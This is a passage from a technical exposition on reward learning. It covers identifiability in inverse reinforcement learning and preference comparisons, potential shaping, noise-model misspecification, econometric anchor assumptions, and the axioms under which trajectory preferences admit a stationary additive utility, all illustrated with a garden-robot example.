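Several utility functions might still fit the data even if the learner had a correct model of the person and could watch the expert forever, or ask the evaluator about every pair of trajectories as often as it liked. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones remain for the standard kinds of data. It treats each kind of data as a function that maps a reward function to the behaviour or pattern of answers it would produce. If two reward functions give the same output, no learner can tell them apart from those data alone. If all the remaining reward functions lead to the same best policy, a learner that only needs a policy can use any of them.

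### Three changes that data can miss

*Positive rescaling* multiplies every step utility by the same positive number. For example, changing the penalties from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2 doubles the utility gaps between the garden routes but keeps the routes in the same order.

Adding a constant c to the utility of every step raises the undiscounted utility of an n-step trajectory by nc. If all trajectories have the same length, the differences between their utilities don't change.

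*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero wherever the task ends. Each step then earns the change in potential on top of its ordinary utility:

$$u'(s_t,a_t)=u(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Over a whole trajectory, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

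$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The trajectory's utility changes by −Φ(s₀), because the potential at sₙ is zero if the task ends there, and γⁿ shrinks towards zero if the task never ends. This change depends only on the starting state, so the machine's actions can't affect it.

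For example, let the potential of each square in the garden be minus its distance from the gate, with no discounting. The robot then gains 1 for every step towards the gate and loses 1 for every step away. Every route from the same starting square to the gate has the same total, and walking back and forth adds nothing to it.

The formula assumes that the state and action determine the next state. When transitions are random, a utility of the form u(s, a) can include only the average potential of the possible next states, which is how Rawat and Rust write it. The potentials then cancel on average but not on every trajectory, because a step may lead to a state with a higher potential than expected. Comparing individual trajectories can therefore sometimes make it possible to detect a shaping term that could never be inferred from behaviour.

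Adding a constant c to each step's utility is potential shaping if the state determines how many steps are left. The potential is then −c times that number. This works for the four garden routes, which all take five steps. It fails if some routes are longer than others, because the starting square would need two different potentials.

### What each kind of data leaves open

The table adapts the results of Skalse and colleagues to a step utility u(s, a). Their theorems also allow the reward to depend on the next state, which adds ambiguity. The table covers only steps that can occur, and the rows with noise assume the learner knows how noisy the person's choices are. The row on single steps follows from the logistic model.

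| Unlimited data | Utilities that the data can't tell apart | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | All those with the same best actions | Yes |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Those that differ by potential shaping | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least those that differ by rescaling, or by shaping with equal potentials at all starting states | Not always, if outcomes depend on chance |
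| Noiseless comparisons of fragments of any length | Those that differ by rescaling, and in some environments many more | Not always, if outcomes depend on chance |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Those that differ by shaping with equal potentials at all starting states | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of single steps | Those that differ by a constant per step | Only if the constant can't change the best policy |
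| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | None | Yes |

Optimal demonstrations determine the utility least closely. One can build another utility function that fits them by choosing any value for each state, then setting utilities so that each best action yields exactly that value and every other action yields less. The theorem also assumes that the expert sometimes takes each of the equally good best actions. Without that assumption, a utility of zero everywhere fits too. Demonstrations also cover only the states that the expert visits, so utilities elsewhere can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it attractive to go there.

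A noisily rational expert reveals more, because how often it takes a worse action shows how much worse that action is. But it only chooses between actions in the same state, so one number per state, its potential, remains undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite state and action spaces to much more general ones, including continuous spaces.

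Comparisons can determine the utility more closely than demonstrations because an evaluator can compare trajectories with different starting points. If the gardener compares a route from the front door with one from the back door, the answers reveal any difference between the potentials of the two doors. Demonstrations don't reveal this difference, because a demonstrator starts wherever they happen to be.

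Fragments settle everything if they can have any length, including zero. The evaluator compares a single step with no step at all, and the learner inverts the logistic formula:

$$u(s,a)=\frac1\eta\log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where P is the probability of preferring the step and η is the evaluator's reliability. If η is 1 and the gardener prefers one muddy step to nothing in 27% of answers, the step is worth −1. This is a strange question to ask anyone, and comparisons of equal-length clips, such as those Christiano and colleagues used, never pose it.

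### Why mistakes are informative

An evaluator who never errs reveals only the order of the trajectories. An exact tie can fix a ratio, so if the gardener is indifferent between one step on flowers and three in mud, *a* must be 3*b*. Without ties, the order may not show whether a gamble is worth taking, as with Xu and colleagues' policies. In a version from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns a prize half the time and loses 10 the other half. An error-free evaluator gives the same answers whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

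This problem can arise without chance. Suppose the gardener compares only single steps and always says that mud is better than flowers. These answers fit a flower penalty of 3 with a mud penalty of either 1 or 2. Route A's two muddy steps are better than route B's one step on flowers if the mud penalty is 1, but worse if it is 2.

In theory, logistic noise solves the gambling problem, because an evaluator makes fewer mistakes when the gap in utility is larger. In practice, the learner would have to distinguish an error rate of about one in 8,100, for a prize of 9, from about one in 60,000, for a prize of 11. It would be easier to ask the evaluator to compare the gamble itself with the safe action. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between such lotteries determine the utility up to rescaling and shaping, even if the evaluator never errs. Their proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's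 result that preferences between lotteries determine the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes.

Choice frequencies indicate strength of preference only if the noise model is right. Suppose the gardener's answers follow the logistic curve with η = 1, except that one answer in ten is a random key press. Over many trials, A beats B 71% of the time instead of 73%, and D beats C 94% of the time instead of over 99%. A learner that ignores the random answers infers gaps of 0.885 and 2.824, when the true gaps are 1 and 5. It then solves

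$$a-2b=0.885,\qquad 3a-4b=2.824,$$

and gets about 1.05 for *a* and 0.08 for *b*. These penalties match both frequencies perfectly, but their ratio is about 12.5 instead of 3, and they rank D above B. The gardener prefers B. The learner got the order of both pairs right and went wrong by reading too much into the percentages.

### A careful gardener or a careless one?

Even with the right noise model, trajectory preferences can't determine the noise level and the size of the utilities separately, so a careful gardener with mild preferences is indistinguishable from a careless one with strong preferences. The probability of preferring τ₁ depends only on η(U(τ₁) − U(τ₂)), so doubling η and halving every utility leaves it unchanged. For example, penalties of 3 and 1 with η = 1 predict the same answers as penalties of 1.5 and 0.5 with η = 2.

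The same is true of demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the learner assumes a reliability different from the expert's, it recovers the expert's reward multiplied by the ratio of the two reliabilities. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes the same equivalence. The table's noisy rows can therefore determine the scale only because η is taken as given.

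The scale of the utility makes no difference to planning, since the best policy is the same at any scale. It matters when the learned utility has to be added to something else, such as the cost of the robot's battery or a second gardener's preferences. The learner might then give the second gardener too much weight just because that gardener answers more consistently.

### Routes of different lengths

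A fifth route, E, goes around the flowers and the mud in eight plain steps. Its utility is 0, so the gardener prefers it to A. Suppose a learner has fitted a utility that subtracts an extra 1 at every step.

| Route | Steps | True utility | With an extra −1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | −7 |
| B | 5 | −3 | −8 |
| C | 5 | −9 | −14 |
| D | 5 | −4 | −9 |
| E | 8 | 0 | −8 |

Comparisons among the first four routes can't reveal the mistake, because it lowers the utility of each by 5. But the fitted utility ranks A above E, while the gardener prefers E. In general, an extra penalty of c per step gives A a utility of −2 − 5c and E a utility of −8c, so the gardener's preference rules out any c of 2/3 or more. If the gardener makes logistic errors with η = 1, how often they choose E over A determines c exactly. They would choose E 88% of the time if c were 0 and 27% if c were 1.

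An error of this kind can reverse the purpose of a task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes a grid in which each step has a utility of −1 until the machine reaches a goal. If the learned utility is +1 per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between trajectories of equal length fit both utilities equally well. The paper reports that methods based on the sum of step utilities performed catastrophically in such tasks without a workaround. It suggests this may partly explain why experimenters often force every episode to have the same length.

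Its alternative is to assume that people judge a segment by its regret, the total over its steps of how far each action falls short of the best available one. The best segments have zero regret, so with unlimited comparisons of equal-length segments the learner can find them and recover the best policies, even if the evaluator never errs. Adding a constant to the reward at every step now affects the comparisons, because it changes which actions are best. But the evaluator has to know what the best actions are. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also notes that regret has better identifiability properties than the sum. It applies the approach of Skalse and colleagues to tasks with several objectives, finding the rewards that produce identical answers and then examining which guarantees still hold.

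### When the surroundings change

In an unchanged environment, most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless because rescaling and potential shaping never change the best policy. A learner that infers the wrong version of the utility still behaves correctly, but it can fail if the consequences of actions change.

Suppose the robot reaches a fork. The left path has two muddy steps and the right path has four, and neither offers any further choices. Turning itself has zero utility. A gardener with η = 1 turns left 88% of the time. Rawat and Rust point out that a trivial estimate, which sets each action's utility to the logarithm of its probability, always fits such behaviour perfectly. Here the estimate is −0.13 for turning left, −2.13 for turning right, and 0 for every later step, including the muddy ones. This is the true utility after potential shaping, which here moves the whole penalty for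 the mud to the fork.

Suppose someone now rebuilds the junction so that a left turn leads to the path with four muddy steps. The robot still turns left, because its learned utility rewards left turns and gives mud no weight. Under the true utility, it would turn right.

Comparing the two complete routes would not have prevented this, since the left route scores 2 higher under both utilities. Comparisons based on regret wouldn't have helped either, because potential shaping leaves the shortfall of every action unchanged, so turning right falls short by 2 under both utilities. But if the gardener judges fragments by the sum of their steps, one comparison between a muddy step and a plain one would expose the error, because the learned utility predicts a tie.

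Watching the gardener at the rebuilt junction would also help, because the gardener would now usually turn right, which the learned utility can't explain. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general result like this in 2021. As Rawat and Rust report it, observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can determine the reward up to a constant. Skalse and colleagues also expect combining environments to help more than combining kinds of data in one environment, because most kinds of data have similar gaps.

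Another option is to let the utility depend only on the state. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) recommends this for transfer to new environments. The learner then can't penalize the turn itself and has to penalize the squares that the turn leads to, so it would handle the rebuilt junction correctly. It might still put the whole penalty on the first square of each path. If someone then built a bridge to the middle of the muddy path, the robot would assign no penalty to the remaining mud.

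Some experimental evidence supports separating the reward from the shaping term. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. A policy from GAIL, the imitation method that T-REX was compared with, failed completely. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a related method that learns the reward and the potential as separate functions, produced a reward that let the ant learn a new way to crawl. The method's guarantee requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state, among other conditions.

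The theoretical results are much worse if the reward may depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, the average reward of any action whose transition probabilities have changed could then be anything. The theorem doesn't apply to u(s, a), so choosing that simpler form is convenient, but it also makes a substantial assumption about the person.

### The same problem in econometrics

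Economists working on dynamic discrete choice, which Rawat and Rust compare with inverse reinforcement learning, encountered this ambiguity independently. They infer preferences from decisions over time to predict the effect of, say, a new tax. Because the tax changes the environment, a utility that only reproduces present behaviour isn't enough.

A garden with 25 squares and four actions has 100 step utilities. The probabilities of the four actions on each square must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 75 independent numbers. The 25 numbers it doesn't determine are the potentials, one for each square.

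The usual remedy is to assume that the utility of one "anchor" action is known in every state, which makes it possible to calculate the others. The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' choice probabilities gives the difference between their long-term values, and the anchor fixes the level of those values. Subtracting the value of the future from an action's long-term value then leaves its step utility. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a more general condition for the same purpose, to select one of the utilities that differ only by shaping, which choices alone can't distinguish.

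Selecting one utility function from those that fit the data doesn't make it the right one. Suppose an economist assumes that turning right at the original fork and every step along the paths have a utility of 0. The left turn then gets a utility of 2, which fits the gardener's choices perfectly but fails at the rebuilt junction. For this reason, Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous".

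Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang estimated the utility readers get from serialised fiction. Readers can stop after any episode, and the study sets their utility after stopping to zero. If the gardener could likewise give up at any point for a known utility, the decision to keep walking would reveal how bad the mud was. Some predictions don't need an anchor, because they are the same under every utility function that fits the data.

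The two fields also explain randomness differently. In inverse reinforcement learning, it usually represents mistakes or a taste for variety. Economists usually assume that people always choose the best option, and that their choices look random because the observer can't see all their reasons. With the standard assumptions, both accounts give the same softmax probabilities, so we can't tell from behaviour which is right. The difference matters if the learner is meant to outperform its expert. A robot that always takes A improves on a gardener who takes B by mistake, but not on one who takes B on days when the mud is deeper.

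People's beliefs are another unknown. A gardener might turn left because they wrongly believe the left path is dry. Both fields usually assume that people know the true transition probabilities. When the reward is known instead, the data can reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis in which the server's reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. The direction of the serves could show how the players thought serve direction affected their chances of winning.

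### When the model of the person is wrong

All these results assume that the model of behaviour is correct. A learner generally can't infer both this model and the reward from someone's behaviour, according to a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann cited in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025). For example, an expert who perfectly maximizes a utility acts exactly like one who perfectly minimizes its negative. The learner therefore has to assume the model or get it from other data.

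*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly how an expert can depart from the standard models without leading the learner to false conclusions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error and finds that a very mild departure can cause a very large error.

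This can happen when a choice is rare. With η = 1, the gardener takes route C about six times in 10,000 crossings, and the ratio of A to C correctly implies a utility gap of 7. If the gardener is distracted on one crossing in 100 and wanders along C, the share of crossings along C rises by only one percentage point, but the same calculation gives a gap of about 4.1.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows, more reassuringly, that if some reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, the learned reward transfers about as well as that behaviour does, apart from estimation error. The two results are compatible because they measure closeness differently. A small change in the reward does limited damage, but a small change in the behaviour, which is all an observer sees, may require a large change in the reward to explain it.

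The error also depends on what the model leaves out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* gives the example of someone who seems to prefer staying at home but is looking after children or has no accessible transport. More data of the same kind would only make the learner more certain of the wrong preference. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behaviour model caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

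## When can a stationary utility represent preferences between trajectories?

Identifiability results assume that a person has a utility function of a particular form. Some preferences don't fit any function of that form, however much data is collected. Giving each trajectory a number requires only weak assumptions about the preferences. Comparing policies by averaging those numbers requires stronger assumptions, and splitting the numbers into utilities for individual steps requires even stronger ones.

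### An order without distances

Suppose an evaluator can compare every pair in a finite set of trajectories, and the comparisons are transitive, so that if τ₁ is at least as good as τ₂ and τ₂ is at least as good as τ₃, then τ₁ is at least as good as τ₃. Then a numerical utility over the trajectories always represents these preferences. For example, each trajectory's utility can be the number of trajectories it is better than. The gardener ranks the routes A, B, D, C from best to worst, so A gets 3, B gets 2, D gets 1 and C gets 0.

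These numbers are an ordinal utility, meaning that only their order matters, so 100, 2, 1 and 0 would represent the ranking just as well. In a cardinal utility, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too. An ordinal utility is enough for choosing a trajectory, but not for choosing a policy when chance affects which trajectory the policy produces.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) gives an example with three trajectories, where τ₁ is the best and τ₃ the worst.

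| | τ₁ | τ₂ | τ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under policy π | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability under policy π′ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| One utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Another utility | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Both utilities rank the trajectories in the same order. Policy π has an average of 3 under either one. Policy π′ has an average of 3.2 under the utility that gives τ₃ a value of 0, but 2.8 under the one that gives it −2. The better policy therefore depends on how bad τ₃ is, which the ranking doesn't show. (The conference paper prints the ranking backwards. The workshop version, *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, has it the right way round.)

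Some policies can still be compared using only a ranking of trajectories. Drago and colleagues prove that π is at least as good as π′ under every compatible utility exactly when, for every n, π is at least as likely as π′ to produce one of the n best trajectories. In the example, π′ is more likely to produce the best trajectory, but π is more likely to produce one of the best two, so which policy is better depends on the compatible utility chosen.

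### Preferences between lotteries

To compare the other policies, the evaluator has to say which gambles are worth taking. A gamble, or lottery, is a probability distribution over trajectories, and every policy produces one. P, Q and R denote lotteries, ≽ means "at least as good as" and ∼ means indifference. The mixture pP + (1 − p)R means running P with probability p and R otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

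| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The evaluator can compare any two lotteries | P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't run in a cycle | If P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R |
| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't change the preference | P ≽ Q exactly when pP + (1 − p)R ≽ pQ + (1 − p)R, for 0 < p < 1 |
| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between | If P ≽ Q ≽ R, then pP + (1 − p)R ∼ Q for some p |

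Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a trajectory utility U whose expected value ranks all lotteries in the same order as the preferences. U is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so it is cardinal.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences over lotteries, and it requires independence and continuity as well as a consistent ranking. People often mistakenly cite it for the ordinal case. Drago and colleagues, for example, credit von Neumann and Morgenstern with showing that any rational agent's preferences come from an underlying utility function. Ranking finitely many trajectories needs no theorem, because each trajectory's utility can be the number of trajectories ranked below it. Drago and colleagues also cite Debreu's 1954 work, which is the better reference for representing a complete ranking with a numerical utility.

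A gardener can rank the four routes in an ordinary way and still violate the continuity axiom. Suppose a gardener cares about flowers first and uses mud only to break ties. This gardener ranks the routes A, D, B, C, and penalties of 5 for a flower and 1 for mud reproduce the ranking. But the gardener also prefers D to a lottery that gives A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, because the lottery puts flowers at risk. The penalties reverse this preference, since the lottery is worth −2.03 and D is worth −4. A flower penalty above 202 would correct the ranking here, but whatever the penalty, a lottery with a small enough chance of B would still be worth more than D.

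Another gardener allows an average of one trampled flower per crossing and, within that limit, wants as little mud as possible. Route C breaks the limit, so this gardener prefers A to C. But taking C on a third of crossings and A on the rest averages exactly one flower, with less mud than A alone, so the gardener prefers the mixture to A. This violates independence, because replacing A with a less preferred route a third of the time should make the lottery worse. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that the theorem does not cover some goals with constraints on averages.

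A best policy may exist even if no reward function expresses the preferences. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) proves this for tasks of fixed length. The proof requires preferences between lotteries to be complete and transitive, and to satisfy a weaker form of independence, in which mixing two lotteries with the same third one can turn a preference into a tie but never reverse it. The gardener who uses mud to break ties meets these conditions. So does someone for whom any chance of a particular disaster makes a lottery worse than every lottery without that risk. Without the weaker form of independence, there may be no policy that stays optimal throughout the task. The paper gives a case where the best plan at the start requires an action that is no longer best when the time comes to take it.

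For the gardener who uses mud only to break ties, a large enough flower penalty would still give the best policy in any one garden with finitely many states and actions. The penalty needed depends on the garden, so a utility learned in one garden may fail in another.

### From whole trajectories to steps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each trajectory a utility but doesn't divide it among the steps. Bowling and colleagues point out that a step's reward can always be defined as the change in the trajectory's utility when that step is added, but this reward depends on the entire history. The preferences must satisfy a further condition for a step's utility to depend only on the current state and action.

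Economists had already met this problem in studying plans for consumption over time. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about such plans imply impatience, at least for broad classes of plans. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state his two central conditions in a convenient form. Here xσ denotes a plan that begins with x and continues as σ.

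*Separability* means that a preference between two openings doesn't depend on what follows, provided that the same thing follows both. For any two-step openings p and q and any continuations σ and τ,

$$p\sigma\succeq q\sigma\iff p\tau\succeq q\tau.$$

*Stationarity* means that a shared first step makes no difference to a preference between what comes after it:

$$x\sigma\succeq x\tau\iff\sigma\succeq\tau.$$

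HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives an example of stationarity in which someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

Under some technical conditions, these two properties hold exactly when the person ranks plans by a discounted sum of utilities, with the same utility function in every period and a constant discount factor between 0 and 1. Bleichrodt and colleagues repaired Koopmans's original argument, in which he had not specified which plans the person was comparing and had unintentionally limited the utility function.

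The theorem doesn't apply directly to a robot's trajectories, because Koopmans's plans never end and the amount consumed can vary continuously, whereas a garden has a finite number of routes. Any stationary utility with a positive discount factor satisfies separability and stationarity, but on a finite set of trajectories, these two conditions don't guarantee that such a utility exists. The theorem also doesn't cover the undiscounted sum that most preference learners use, because that sum may not converge over an infinite plan.

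Bowling and colleagues give a condition that covers finite trajectories, with or without discounting. They call it temporal γ-indifference. Let xP be the lottery P with the step x placed in front of every trajectory. For each step x there must be a number γ(x) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries P and Q,

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,xP+\frac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\,Q\ \sim\ \frac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,xQ+\frac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\,P.$$

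Putting the same step in front of two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(x). The simplest case is γ(x) = 1. In that case, if a coin toss decides which of two trajectories the robot follows, the evaluator doesn't mind which of the two has an extra step added in front, even if one trajectory is much better than the other.

To see why this produces a sum, take the average utility of each side and multiply by 1 + γ(x):

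$$U(xP)+\gamma(x)U(Q)=U(xQ)+\gamma(x)U(P).$$

Rearranging shows that U(xP) − γ(x)U(P) is the same for every lottery P, so it depends only on x and can be written u(x). Then U(xP) = u(x) + γ(x)U(P), and applying this repeatedly splits the utility into one term per step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries have this form exactly when they satisfy the four earlier axioms and temporal γ-indifference.

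When γ(x) is the same for every step, the result is the undiscounted sum if γ(x) is 1 and Abbeel and Ng's discounted sum if it is below 1. The theorem also allows γ(x) to differ between steps, so it covers more than stationary utilities with a single discount factor.

The new axiom is close to Koopmans's stationarity, which Epstein (1983) had already extended from deterministic plans to lotteries. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the other four axioms, temporal γ-indifference with any positive γ(x), including values above 1, is equivalent to requiring that xP ≽ xQ exactly when P ≽ Q. This condition is much stronger for lotteries than for single trajectories, because a shared first step that preserves the order of all lotteries must also preserve the relative sizes of differences in utility.

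All these conditions apply to every sequence of steps, including those the environment could never produce, so an evaluator who has only compared possible trajectories can't fully confirm that the conditions hold.

### When only the first flower matters

The gardener in the earlier example cares whether the robot tramples any flowers, but not how many. They prefer A to B, are indifferent between B and C, and prefer A to D. This ranking is complete and transitive, so an ordinal utility over trajectories can represent it, but no stationary step utility based on flowers and mud can.

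As before, the tie between B and C forces the flower penalty *a* to be 0. The mud penalty *b* would then have to be negative to rank A above B, but positive to rank A above D.

Adding up whole routes also shows the contradiction. Four crossings by A and one by C put the robot on flowers three times and in mud eight times, as do three crossings by B and two by D. Any sum of step utilities therefore gives both sets of crossings the same total. But this gardener should value the first set more, because it replaces two Bs and two Ds with As, which are better, and one B with a C, which is just as good.

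This kind of check works for any finite set of comparisons. No undiscounted sum can fit a list of comparisons if at least one preference is strict and the winning trajectories, taken together, contain exactly the same steps as the losing ones, counting repeats. Conversely, by a standard result about linear inequalities, if no such list exists, some step utility fits every comparison.

The gardener's preferences also violate stationarity. If trampling the first flower lowers the gardener's utility by 3 and stepping in mud lowers it by 1, the gardener would rather the robot stepped in mud than on a flower. After one trampled flower, the preference reverses, because trampling another doesn't lower utility further. Adding a trampled flower to the start of both trajectories therefore changes mud's advantage from 2 to −1, so γ would have to be −½, which the axiom doesn't allow.

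Once the state records whether the bed is already ruined, a sum of step utilities fits again.

| Route | First flower | Later flowers | Mud | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case from Abel and colleagues (2021), in which a machine should choose different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. The right choice in one state therefore depends on the choice in the other. Recording the earlier choice also solves this problem.

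### What the extra memory costs

For a garden with 25 squares and four actions, recording whether the bed is ruined doubles the number of step utilities from 100 to 200. If the garden has ten beds and the gardener cares about each one separately, the state must include ten such records. Their 1,024 possible combinations give 25,600 states and 102,400 step utilities. The worst-case number of comparisons in Xu and colleagues' bound grows at least in proportion to the number of states, so it would rise more than a thousandfold.

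Features can avoid most of this added complexity. If the designer knows that only the first footprint in a bed matters, one weight for "first footprint" can serve all ten beds. But this is hard to know in advance. A designer who leaves out the record will get contradictory answers from the gardener, and a fitting method that allows for mistakes will treat some of them as noise.

The policy also needs the record. Suppose the robot's last step must be onto a flower or into mud. It should choose mud if the bed is intact and the flower if the bed is already ruined. A policy based only on the current square can't do both. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that, when preferences guarantee a best policy, a policy based on limited information can be optimal only if one action is best for all the histories that give it the same information.

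If the state contains the whole history, as it does for a language model, requiring a stationary utility adds no restriction, and answers about one trajectory may reveal little about another. Bowling and colleagues note that a machine with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole history. A designer who observes more than the machine could compute the reward for it, but the machine might still lack the information it needs to act well.

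### The closest additive utility

Instead of enlarging the state, a learner can accept a step utility that fits imperfectly. Drago and colleagues show how to find the closest one. They start from a complete ranking of the trajectories and look for two things at once, a trajectory utility U that respects the ranking and a reward r whose sums come as close to U as possible:

$$\eta^*=\min_{U,\,r}\ \|U-Nr\|_2^2.$$

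The matrix N has a row for each trajectory and a column for each combination of state, action and time step. An entry is 1 if the trajectory takes that action in that state at that time, and 0 otherwise, so Nr lists the total reward of each trajectory. The best trajectory must have a utility of 1 and the worst 0, and each trajectory's utility must exceed that of the next one in the ranking by at least a chosen amount ε. The resulting problem is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. If η\* is zero, the ranking has an additive utility.

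The fitted reward may lead to a worse policy, but Drago and colleagues prove that the loss in average utility is at most 2√η\*. No trajectory's fitted utility differs from U by more than √η\*, so in the worst case the average fitted utility is √η\* too high for the selected policy and √η\* too low for the best policy.

The same method measures how badly a stationary utility fits the preferences of the gardener who minds only the first footprint. In this example, the step utility depends only on whether the robot is on a flower, in mud or on plain ground, routes the gardener ranks equally must have equal utility, and ε is 0.1.

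| Route | Utility chosen by the program | Closest sum | Gardener's own utility, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

The squared error η\* is about 0.16, so the bound on the loss is about 0.80, which is a weak guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. The fitted utility ranks B first, so the robot takes B instead of A. It loses 0.1 according to the program's utility and 0.5 according to the gardener's own.

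The program chose the compatible utility that was easiest to approximate, and the guarantee applies only to that one. If the evaluator has supplied only a ranking, nothing in the program's input shows that the gardener sees a much larger gap between A and B. The example with two policies has the same problem, because the ranking doesn't determine how much a loss matters.

The original program allows a different reward at each time step. Requiring a stationary utility restricts the choice of rewards, so the error can only stay the same or increase. Suppose an evaluator compares two trajectories that contain the same steps in a different order, and prefers the one where the mud comes early. Rewards that depend on the time step can fit this preference perfectly. A stationary undiscounted utility gives both trajectories the same total, so its best fit is 0.5 for each, with a squared error of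 0.5.

Drago and colleagues solve for the reward with the formula r = (NᵀN)⁻¹NᵀU. The inverse doesn't exist for any task with more than one time step, although they state that it does if the set contains all possible trajectories. Every trajectory takes exactly one action in one state at each time step, so the columns of N for any one step add up to a column of ones. Because this sum is the same for every step, the columns of N are linearly dependent. For example, adding 1 to every reward at the first step and subtracting 1 from every reward at the second doesn't change any trajectory's total. The pseudo-inverse solves this problem by giving the smallest of the equally good solutions, r = N⁺U. The minimum error and the bound stay the same.

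The number of trajectories is a more serious limitation. The program has one variable for each trajectory, and a task with 25 squares, four actions and five steps would have ten billion trajectories if any square could follow any other. The method measures how well a sum can fit a small set of trajectories, but the number of variables makes it impractical for learning a large task.

### Trajectories that the evaluator can't compare

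Some evaluators can't rank every pair of trajectories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives justice and mercy as values that may be incomparable, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can't express goals that allow incomparability or incommensurability.

When a single number can't represent a set of preferences, several numbers sometimes can. A gardener who has no rate for trading flowers against mud can give each route one score for flowers and another for mud. One route is better than another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. These two scores reproduce the partial order of the four routes.

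Drago and colleagues prove that any partial ranking of finitely many trajectories can be represented by some set of scores. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Their faster method uses as many scores as there are trajectories in the largest group where no two are comparable. In the garden, that number is two, which is also the minimum.

Comparing policies also becomes harder. To show that one policy is better whatever the missing comparisons might be, the learner has to consider every complete ranking that agrees with the partial one. The garden example has only six such rankings, but 20 trajectories with no comparisons among them would have more than two quintillion. Drago and colleagues found no efficient method and suspect that none exists.

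### Preferences that form a cycle

No assignment of scores can represent a cycle of preferences, because a route would have to score higher than itself. Cycles can arise even when everyone has sensible preferences. Suppose three gardeners share the garden and vote on routes A, B and E, where E is the eight-step path that avoids both flowers and mud.

| Gardener | Cares most about | Then about | Ranking |
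|---|---|---|---|
| First | A short route | Flowers | A, B, E |
| Second | Mud | A short route | B, E, A |
| Third | Flowers | Mud | E, A, B |

Two of the three gardeners prefer A to B, two prefer B to E, and two prefer E to A. Each gardener's ranking has a step utility, but the majority's preferences don't, because they form a cycle (Condorcet's paradox). One person's preferences can also form a cycle if they choose whichever option is better on two out of three features.

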